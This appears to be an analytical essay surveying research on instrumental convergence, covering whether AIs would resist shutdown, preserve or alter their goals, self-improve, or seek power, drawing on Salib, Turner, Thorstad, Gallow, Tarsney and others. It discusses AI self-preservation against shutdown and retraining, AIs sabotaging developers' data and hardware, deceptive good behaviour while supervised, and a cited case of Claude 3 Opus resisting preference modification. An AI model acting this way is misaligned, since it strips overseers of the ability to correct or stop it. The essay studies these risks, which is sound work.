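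Patel also observed that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics, so someone can seek the truth in one field without having good values. Musk conceded that his plan offered only probabilities and said he doesn't expect people to stay in control of an AI far more intelligent than they are. So even if his whole argument is right, the AI spares people but doesn't obey them. Alexander had argued in 2023 that if you build an AI to follow orders, you can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop, but if you build it to be curious, you may not be able to stop it.

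It is less clear how far the idea guides engineering at xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI unit. Musk told Patel that the company was building "debuggers" to trace a model's mistakes and attempted deceptions to their origin, which is a more conventional approach to safety. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* quotes a post in which he gives Grok, the company's model, the goals of curiosity about "the deeper truth" and appreciation of beauty.

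### How a means can become an end

An AI could also come to value knowledge for its own sake by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how a system that learns its reward from human choices can mistake a means for an end. Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys vegetables, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. An assistant that can't tell which might keep serving her vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

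A common training method asks people to choose between short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider where each clip is heading. The learned reward therefore mixes the true reward of a situation with its value, meaning the future reward it is likely to lead to:

Learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

β measures how far the method confuses the two. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips show single steps, and the comparisons link up all the possible situations, the method learns the value alone, so β is 1.

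They show the danger with a three-state model that could represent an AI scientist's work. In the first state, the AI waits for a promising lead and earns a reward of 0. In the second, it gathers data and earns −1, because this is expensive. In the third, it finds a cure and earns a large reward, then returns to waiting. It can stay in the second state for as long as it chooses.

Suppose a cure is worth 100 and a lead takes 100 steps on average to arrive. Each cure then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives 5 for gathering data, because people approve of it as progress. Under this learned reward, finding cures earns about 1.03 per step, while gathering data forever earns 5 per step. So the AI gathers data forever and never finds another cure, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that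 any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again.

The proof applies only to their three-state example, and they expect their exact formula to be too strict for real cases. But something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung because the learned reward gave it credit for being on the ladder.

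An AI scientist with this fault might not resemble Orseau's agents at all. An information-seeking agent learns little or nothing from observing the same thing again, but an AI whose learned reward favours whatever looks like research could repeat the same experiment indefinitely. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down and reward it for steps in that direction, it may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, a system resists shutdown because it needs to stay on to achieve some other goal.

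### Can an AI have knowledge without goals?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid the problem by building an AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it "Scientist AI". It would help researchers make discoveries, including in AI safety, and could act as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build. It would have extensive knowledge but no goals to pursue, so the reasons an AI might resist people wouldn't apply to it.

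But useful prediction may still require choosing actions. Scientists learn by running experiments, and something has to decide which ones to run. If researchers always run the experiment that the AI ranks as most informative, then they and the AI together behave like an information-seeking agent. They can avoid this by asking the AI to predict each experiment's results and possible harms, and then choosing for themselves. That is slower, though, and a competitor may let the AI choose instead.

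Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose people ask the AI how likely a bank is to fail. If it answers 5 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5 percent, but if it answers 90 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90 percent. Either answer would be accurate, so a system whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Developers could avoid this by having the AI estimate what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that estimate would be less useful to people deciding what to do once the answer was public.

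## Would an AI risk changing itself?

An AI with goals could lose them by improving itself. Omohundro expected his chess robot to deal with this danger by studying itself carefully, and then to improve itself. The law professor Peter Salib expects most AIs in that position to refrain from improving themselves.

Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Lawfare, 2024) that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to build an AI more capable than itself. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. When the steel AI starts dismantling the paperclip AI's hardware, the paperclip AI realises its mistake and tries to disable it. But the steel AI has its own reason to survive, and it destroys its maker.

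Salib agrees that greater capability helps with nearly any goal. But the original AI benefits only if the improved system shares its goals, and he thinks an AI would find this about as hard to arrange as humans do.

### Can an AI pass on its goals?

The paperclip AI could avoid its first mistake by giving its successor a copy of its own objective function, the rule used to score a system during training. The successor may still become a rival. If the function scores each system only on the paperclips it makes itself, the two systems compete for the same metal, and the successor is better at getting it.

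The AI could instead reward both systems with a single score, or it could retrain itself and become the successor. Salib thinks these approaches would also fail because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns in training to pursue something that usually accompanies what its designers reward, and keeps pursuing it even in situations where the two no longer occur together.

He cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned reward only for opening chests with keys. Each key opened one chest. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. The researchers then tested the AI with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

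An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. Its successor, trained with the same objective function, might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would be an improvement according to the objective function, but according to the original AI's values, it would waste metal that could have been bent. The original AI can easily copy the objective function, but its actual values are stored somewhere in billions of weights, and neither the AI nor anyone else knows how to find them.

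Salib expects this to happen to most highly capable systems. Many possible goals fit the training equally well, so a system's early rewards will probably come from pursuing one of the wrong ones. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. Natural selection, for instance, favoured genetic fitness but produced people who care about food and sex. Salib asks how many of us would give up the goal of not starving to have descendants who were 20 percent more fertile.

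An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. The copies would have identical goals, but they would compete with each other if the goal referred to the AI itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". Salib thinks that goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He adds that a large group of copies could act in ways that its members don't intend, as companies and governments often do. The AI could reduce both risks by making temporary copies that each do one job and then delete themselves.

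Faster hardware seems safer still, and Salib concedes that it carries relatively little risk. But he suggests that a large speedup could change an AI's priorities, as it presumably would for a simulated human brain that ran so fast that the outside world seemed almost motionless. He also expects that getting the hardware would take many real-world steps, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give people more chances to notice and stop the AI.

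This is a large concession, because an AI that wants more chips or more information about the world can usually get them without retraining itself or building a successor. Salib's argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt that an AI would rewrite itself than to doubt that it would accumulate computing power. If people discovered the chip factory and tried to stop it, they would be in the kind of conflict with the AI that the original argument predicts.

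### Specialists that turn on their maker

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model is set in a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. A paperclip AI enters this economy with no power. If it could build up enough power without giving up too much, it would take all the resources.

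But Gans makes two strong assumptions. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with narrower goals. The second is that gaining power requires special capabilities, so the paperclip AI needs a specialist whose goal is to accumulate power. Once switched on, this specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use every resource to become even stronger. So if the paperclip AI could make 1,000 paperclips with what it has, but none after switching on the specialist, it would leave the specialist off.

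Gans's AI does switch on specialists that research better ways to turn materials into paperclips, because they have no power to take its resources. So it still seeks knowledge, but not power. Gans concludes that such an AI would get its resources by voluntary trade, and that its existence couldn't make people worse off. This conclusion depends on keeping research and power apart, which would be difficult in practice. For example, a research AI that discovered how to break into banks would have gained power.

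Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over everything it takes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was done, so it would keep accumulating power with resources the paperclip AI wanted. The second is that a single AI might learn to accumulate power without losing its original goal. The danger would then return, and Gans says his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible.

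Salib doubts that an AI would have to improve itself through narrow specialists. He also doubts Gans's premise that an AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting another system to share its goals. His own argument allows for other routes to improvement and for an AI that eventually solves alignment. But it still assumes that alignment would be hard for a while, since otherwise the AI would have no reason to wait before improving itself.

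### How sure would it have to be?

"Hard" doesn't tell us whether an AI would take the risk. Suppose an AI can achieve 40 percent of what it wants as it is. If it improves itself and its goal survives, it will achieve 90 percent. If the goal is lost, it will achieve nothing. With p as the probability that the goal survives, it should change itself only if:

90p > 40, so p > 0.44

An AI with a more than even chance of preserving its goal should therefore change itself, despite a serious risk of losing everything it cares about.

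Now suppose that the AI expects to achieve only 10 percent if it stays as it is, perhaps because people will soon shut it down. The condition becomes 90p > 10, so p only has to exceed about 0.11. The AI has less to lose, so it should accept a much riskier change. The same applies to an AI that expects its developers to retrain it with different goals. The prospect of human control can thus weaken the caution that Salib relies on.

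The threshold also falls if a changed goal isn't a complete loss. If a successor with changed goals would still achieve 30 percent of what the original AI wanted, the original needs only a 0.17 probability of preserving its goals. But an AI that already achieves most of what it wants should be more careful. One that achieves 90 percent now and could achieve 99 percent after another improvement needs a probability of 0.91. A long series of self-improvements would therefore require the AI to keep getting better at preserving its goals.

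A self-improving AI could start with the safest changes. Adding a faster processor, a calculator or a search tool probably wouldn't alter its goals, and it could then use its extra ability to check more ambitious changes. People do something similar when they take up meditation or drink coffee without worrying that they will become someone else. But small risks accumulate. If the AI's goals have a 99 percent chance of surviving each change, their chance of surviving 82 changes is below 44 percent.

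Keeping a backup wouldn't by itself protect the AI's goals, since an AI with new goals would have no reason to restore the old version. The original AI would do better to stay in charge, modify a copy and test the copy before trusting it. But a capable copy might behave well only until the tests were over, which is the same difficulty human developers face when they test new models before release.

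Some goals are also easier to pass on than others. An AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi can check its successor's work fairly easily. An AI with many complicated values, some of them learned from people, would find it much harder to tell whether its successor shared them all. If so, the AIs with the simplest and least human goals would have the least reason to avoid changing themselves. Salib doubts that trained systems would have goals as tidy as "bend metal", which he uses only as an example. He is probably right about today's methods, but an AI that designed its successor in some other way might not have this problem.

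### Which ability comes first?

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. He rates how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be to people as follows, before considering how likely each one is.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
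|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

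Salib thinks an AI would most likely become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system with its own goals. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that an improved system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also be very good at machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many ways to build a capable AI and few that give it the goals its maker intended. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at AI research, and nobody had solved alignment.

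He therefore predicts that progress will pause when AIs reach roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any say. People would have a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, the pause might not happen, but he thinks this would be good news, because people can already improve AI and so would probably solve the easier problem soon.

Salib also suggests that AIs afraid of being surpassed might cooperate to stop people from building better ones. They could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or damage their hardware. They would have another motive too, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He presents this as a way AIs might save us from ourselves. But an AI that sabotages its developers' work is resisting human control, even if it has no desire to become more capable.

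So far, the evidence is mostly against Salib's prediction. Models can now do much of the research that GPT-4 couldn't, and Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision. If being able to explain the risk were enough to make a model hold back, we might expect these models to be more reluctant. But the test is imperfect, because the models may not yet be as capable as the ones Salib had in mind. Companies also decide whether to train a successor, and they can retrain a model without its agreement. Salib allows for this, and separately warns about narrow systems that help people improve AI without any idea of their own goals.

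A model may also not think about its goals in the way he supposes. The forum post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* predicts that developers will keep reminding an agent of the user's current task, so an agent given a coding problem might act as though solving it were its main goal. It could later find reasons to think its main goal was something else. Before then, it might build its own replacement without asking whether the replacement would have the same goals. We couldn't rely on it not to ask, because the question might occur to it halfway through the job.

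### When does an agent protect its goals?

Researchers have studied the same problem with mathematical models. In 2011, Laurent Orseau, who also defined the knowledge-seeking agents, and Mark Ring modelled agents that can change their own programs through some of their actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model. Its agent can change its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, either directly or by changing its utility function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a fixed policy can include instructions for learning from experience.

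"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current utility function.

They illustrate the danger with an AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI expects to win six of its next ten games, and each win is worth 1. After the command, every game would be worth 1 whatever the result, so the AI would stop trying and win none.

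Suppose an agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at that time. It expects a utility of 10 from sending the command and 6 from playing on, so it sends the command. Everitt and colleagues observe that from then on it only has to make sure nobody changes it back. It has abandoned the task its designers gave it and now has a reason to resist them.

An agent that uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that changing it would affect its play expects six wins either way. Even a trivial advantage, such as saving a little memory, could lead it to send the command that makes the change. An agent that uses its present utility function and foresees the effect expects six wins without the command and none after it, so it leaves its utility function alone.

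Hibbard had proved a weaker version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement, on the grounds that a change with no benefit isn't worth the effort. As Everitt and colleagues point out, he showed that one of the agent's best policies leaves it unmodified, while they show that essentially all of them do. The stronger result is more useful for safety, since we want to know that things can't go wrong.

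The result still allows a careful agent to improve itself. Everitt and colleagues chose not to penalise self-modification in the utility function, partly because a penalty might prevent useful changes, such as faster code that behaves in essentially the same way. They mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

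In their model the agent selects its new policy or utility function directly, so it knows what the change will be, whereas an AI that retrains a neural network doesn't know exactly what policy or goals will result. The theory therefore supports Salib's view that a rational AI would want to keep its goals, but it doesn't show how often uncertainty about retraining would stop the AI from improving itself. That depends on the probabilities in the earlier example, which nobody knows.

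"Harmless" here means only that the agent will keep pursuing its original goal. This is a problem if its designers chose that goal badly, because the agent's reason not to change the goal is also a reason to stop people from correcting it.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, distinguish between choosing your ends for good reasons and taking suitable means to them, which is all that Bostrom's thesis is about. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails, it no longer has that goal.

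In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and the wall will stay as it is. She knows this and doesn't press the button. The paper's view implies that she is never irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second.

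The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she wants a blue wall and knows she must press the button to get one. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when it fails. But the critic is objecting to Marian's choice on the first day, when she passes up a necessary means to something she still wants, and what she wants on the second day doesn't change that.

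Another participant in the discussion describes the disagreement in terms of two ways to value the future. V is how much the agent values what happens at each time t:

By its present goal: Σ V_now(what happens at time t)

By its goal at each time: Σ V_t(what happens at time t)

An agent that uses the first sum will protect its goal. An agent that uses the second would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, as the chess player did with its command. Southan denies that the paper is about this second kind of agent or predicts what any agent will do. It claims only that an agent that changed its goal wouldn't be making a mistake about means. He also grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational, though not required.

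The critics seem right about the agents Omohundro had in mind. An agent that maximises expected utility compares its options using the utility function it has when it chooses. It won't abandon its goal if doing so would lead to less of what it values now, even though it would be content afterwards.

Southan does show that this conclusion depends on how the agent values the future. You can imagine a system that pursues a goal while it has it but doesn't care about losing it. One participant objects that this is hardly a goal, since you would be more or less lying if you told your boss that your goal was to finish a report but didn't care whether it got finished. Whatever we call it, such a system would be less likely to resist retraining, but it would also lack Salib's reason for caution about improving itself. If developers managed to build one, they would remove one source of conflict, but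 also one of the things that might have slowed the AI's growth.

There is some evidence that a trained model can act as if it wanted to keep its goals. The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important (IABIED Resources)* cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted an attempt to modify its preferences, and says that well-informed people had predicted this in the 2000s. The result fits the prediction, but a model that imitated human characters might behave the same way. A model that resists a change people want to make, as Claude did, might also still accept a change it chose for itself.

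## Does an AI that gains more options have more reason to resist shutdown?

Russell's coffee robot avoids shutdown because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. But shutdown would serve some other goals. An AI that wanted only to use as little electricity as possible would do best to turn itself off. To generalize about AIs, we need to know how many goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, and whether that number rises as the AI gains more options.

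### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems on this. It uses a Markov decision process, as Russell did. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and each state has a reward. The agent discounts later rewards at a rate γ, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value if γ is 0.5, and about nine tenths if γ is 0.99.

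Turner and colleagues leave the rewards blank and ask which actions would be best under most ways of filling them in. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. V\*(s, R) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

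They illustrate this with a small map. An agent at a junction can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't return from any of these. The right-hand room has two spots where the agent can stay. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after one step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. For a very patient agent, the left-hand room has a power of 7/12, because the agent can collect the reward for one of the spots only every other step.

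The theorems don't need the rewards to be random in this way. Suppose the shutdown state is worth 3, both spots on the left are worth 2 and both spots on the right are worth 1. The agent then shuts down, but if you swap the 3 with either of the 1s, going right becomes best. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown can be rearranged like this into two others that favour the right-hand room, one for each spot where the agent could settle. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most rearrangements of the same rewards.

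Their result about shutdown applies to agents so patient that they care only about their average reward in the long run. If such an agent can choose among several lasting states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. Shutdown is one of these states, because the agent can never leave it, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

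An agent with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) cares only about the next state, so it has no reason to prefer an action that leaves more options for later. Keeping options open isn't necessarily harmful. The same theorems suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase, because it couldn't undo the damage.

In these models, the agent chooses between a path that ends and paths that continue, with no penalty for continuing and nobody trying to switch it off. Turner and colleagues are extrapolating when they write that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjecture that the agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they state that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

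### What happens as the options multiply?

To simplify the model further, suppose a patient agent can shut down or go on to any one of n lasting outcomes, and the value of each, including shutdown, is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then as likely as any other outcome to be the best of the n + 1, so its chance is 1/(n + 1), which falls as the number of options grows.

| Other lasting outcomes (n) | Chance that shutdown is best | Average loss if people shut the agent down |
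|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.41 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.49 |

If greater capability means being able to reach more outcomes, a more capable agent is more likely to prefer staying on. The last column gives the average difference between the agent's best outcome and shutdown, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2) − 1/2. Going from 9 outcomes to 99 makes shutdown ten times less likely to be best but increases this difference by only a fifth. So the agent with 99 outcomes is more likely to have some reason to resist, but it wouldn't usually accept a much bigger risk to do so.

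An agent can gain options just by learning. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five lasting outcomes, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. With the same random rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 if it learns to reach all five, even though the world stays the same and the agent acquires no new resources.

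But greater capability doesn't always bring new outcomes. A stronger chess program can still only win, draw or lose, though it wins more often. And the path with the most options may not be the best one for an agent's goal. In another of their examples, one path leads to three lasting outcomes, and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path gives the agent more power (3/4 rather than 2/3), but for two thirds of goals it is a detour.

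In these models, options are useful only as a means to an outcome the agent wants. In 2013, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer went further and proposed that intelligent behaviour could itself arise from keeping as many futures open as possible. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that people deliberately restrict their options when they marry, which doesn't make them unintelligent. The objection seems right to me about ordinary life, but it doesn't affect Turner's agent, which gives up its other options once it has found the outcome it wants.

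### Dreamland

Counting arguments depend on what you count as a separate outcome. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point against the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. The agent can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

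Suppose that, for the agent with 99 other lasting outcomes, Dreamland contains 891 states, each with its own random value. The best of the 990 outcomes then has an 891/990, or 90 percent, chance of being in Dreamland. The agent had a 1 percent chance of preferring shutdown, but it has a 90 percent chance of preferring Dreamland, where people are just as safe from it.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept the result, but then developers could remove the danger by giving every AI a Dreamland. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that the 891 states are much the same and value them alike. The second reply is more natural, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states.

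A defender could count only the outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. If the agent distinguishes just 11 kinds of state in Dreamland, the chance that it prefers to go there falls to 11/110, or 10 percent. If it distinguishes only one, the chance is 1 percent, as it was for shutdown. The world outside probably contains more variety than Dreamland, so the original conclusion may well hold. But it depends on an assumption about which differences the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to apply without any knowledge of its goals.

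### From useful to pursued

Even if staying on would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would fight for it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

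Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so he wants to be paid. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people would try to take over the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

He also objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. An AI could want to stay on in order to save the whales, for example. This is a good objection to using the theorems to argue for catastrophe. It matters less for the narrower question of whether an AI would resist human control, since an AI that refuses to be switched off is resisting control whatever its goal.

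Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also separates what would be useful from what an agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he probably won't try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He then asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were random. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either one, however you describe them.

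When Sia has more actions to choose from, or makes a series of choices, Gallow does find some tendencies. She is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because a gamble over many outcomes mixes good ones with bad and so is seldom the best option. The effect can be small. In one of his examples, her probabilities of choosing each of three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent. She also tends to keep her present desires in many simple cases.

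She also tends to prefer actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for 100 days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she can commit to a plan, only one of her 100 possible plans is to take the first day's prize, so there is a 99 percent chance that she waits. Shutdown was unlikely for an agent with 99 other outcomes for the same reason.

Yet Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to protect her survival, improve her own mind or acquire resources. Survival might give her more choices, but if she is highly disruptive, it might also leave more to chance than her destruction would. Improving her mind could leave more to chance too, since she wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards.

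Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He would rather know how likely it is to seek power when it has only a small chance of success and failure would have serious consequences. None of these theorems gives that probability.

### Can we rank situations by power?

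Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He treats a situation as a set of lotteries, meaning all the ways an agent in it could arrange the probabilities of the final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the agent's influence in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

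Suppose a treaty has a 30 percent chance of passing if an AI shuts down. If the AI stays on, it can leave the chance at 30 percent, lower it to 20 or raise it to 40. It therefore does better by staying on, whether it wants the treaty to pass or fail. Tarsney shows that free information fits the same pattern, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, as in Good's theorem. Computing power also fits if it helps with every goal, but he admits this assumption is a bigger idealisation.

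Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they make different assumptions about what the agent can care about. Tarsney supposes that an agent could bring about the same result by staying on and doing nothing as by shutting down. Gallow allows for the agent to care which of the two happens. If people have asked an AI to shut down, they get what they asked for only if it does. An AI that cares about this loses something by staying on, even if it then does nothing.

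There is also no complete ranking of situations by power that would predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Tarsney proves this with an example. With ten possible outcomes, an agent could either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one should rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome should make that one more likely, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Neither option is simply "more power", so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

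The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. An AI in a world of many competing powers would have no such prospect, and Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power might then be little help in predicting its behaviour. Greater capability could therefore strengthen the case for resistance, but the size of the effect depends on how capable everyone else is.

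Power doesn't have to lead to conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without having taken power from the others. They would come into conflict only if they wanted different toppings and weren't willing to defer.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that we can identify a reason for an AI to resist shutdown without averaging over random goals. If an AI treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it, any chance that people will override it reduces what it can expect to achieve, as it did for the coffee robot. The AI could reduce that loss by force, but it could also comply, make itself indispensable or influence its overseers never to want to intervene. Clark concedes that without knowing the size of the loss, we have "an incentive, not a prediction".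 His argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, such as those Elliott Thornley has proposed to make shutdown acceptable to the agent.

### Are trained goals anything like random ones?

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Thorstad therefore argues that it isn't luck if an AI with a reasonable moral education prefers shutdown to harming people, even if most rearrangements of its values would reverse that preference. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If you swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options gives him more ways to do wrong without making him much more likely to do so.

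He supports this with a small test. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could carry out such a plan.

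Krakovna and Kramar try to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent ends up with a goal drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour in training would be optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

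Training places no limits on the rewards of states the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar can rearrange those rewards without changing how the agent behaved in training. They suppose the agent enters an entirely new situation, where it can shut down or reach n states that it can keep revisiting. A patient enough agent would then do better by avoiding shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training, the same fraction as in the simple counting example.

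Their model makes shutdown less attractive in one respect, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With γ at 0.9, a state that the agent can enter at once and occupy forever is worth ten times its one-step reward, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times that one-step reward. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens 5 percent of the time, even when the agent has only one alternative to shutdown.

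The proof assumes that neither the shutdown state nor any other state the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge this assumption and two others: that the agent learns a goal at all, and that the goal is a random choice from those that fit its training. If a developer trained an AI to accept shutdown in thousands of varied situations, the AI would probably carry some of that acceptance over to the next situation instead of valuing shutdown there at random. But it might carry over the wrong lesson, as happened in CoinRun. For example, it might accept shutdown only when its task is finished.

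Turner came to doubt that optimal agents were the right thing to study. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) stresses that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal at getting reward. In another piece from the same year, which Krakovna and Kramar cite, Turner argued that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward at all. If so, results about most reward functions don't automatically apply to most trained agents.

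Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a broader condition they call retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to many others. They show that if a way of making decisions is retargetable, most of its settings lead it to seek power. This answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because developers don't choose the settings at random either.

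Training could also make matters worse than a random draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an AI with goals of its own that behaves well while it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. It earns high rewards, which reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. The paper predicts that such an AI would seek power more openly once it recognised that training was over. This is a hypothesis about how training might go wrong, but it means we can't assume an AI is safe just because its goals aren't random.

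We can combine the two ideas in a rough calculation. Let t be the probability that training succeeds in making an AI prefer shutdown whenever people ask for it. If training fails, suppose that the AI's goals are random, as in the counting example. Then:

P(AI prefers to stay on) = (1 − t) × n/(n + 1)

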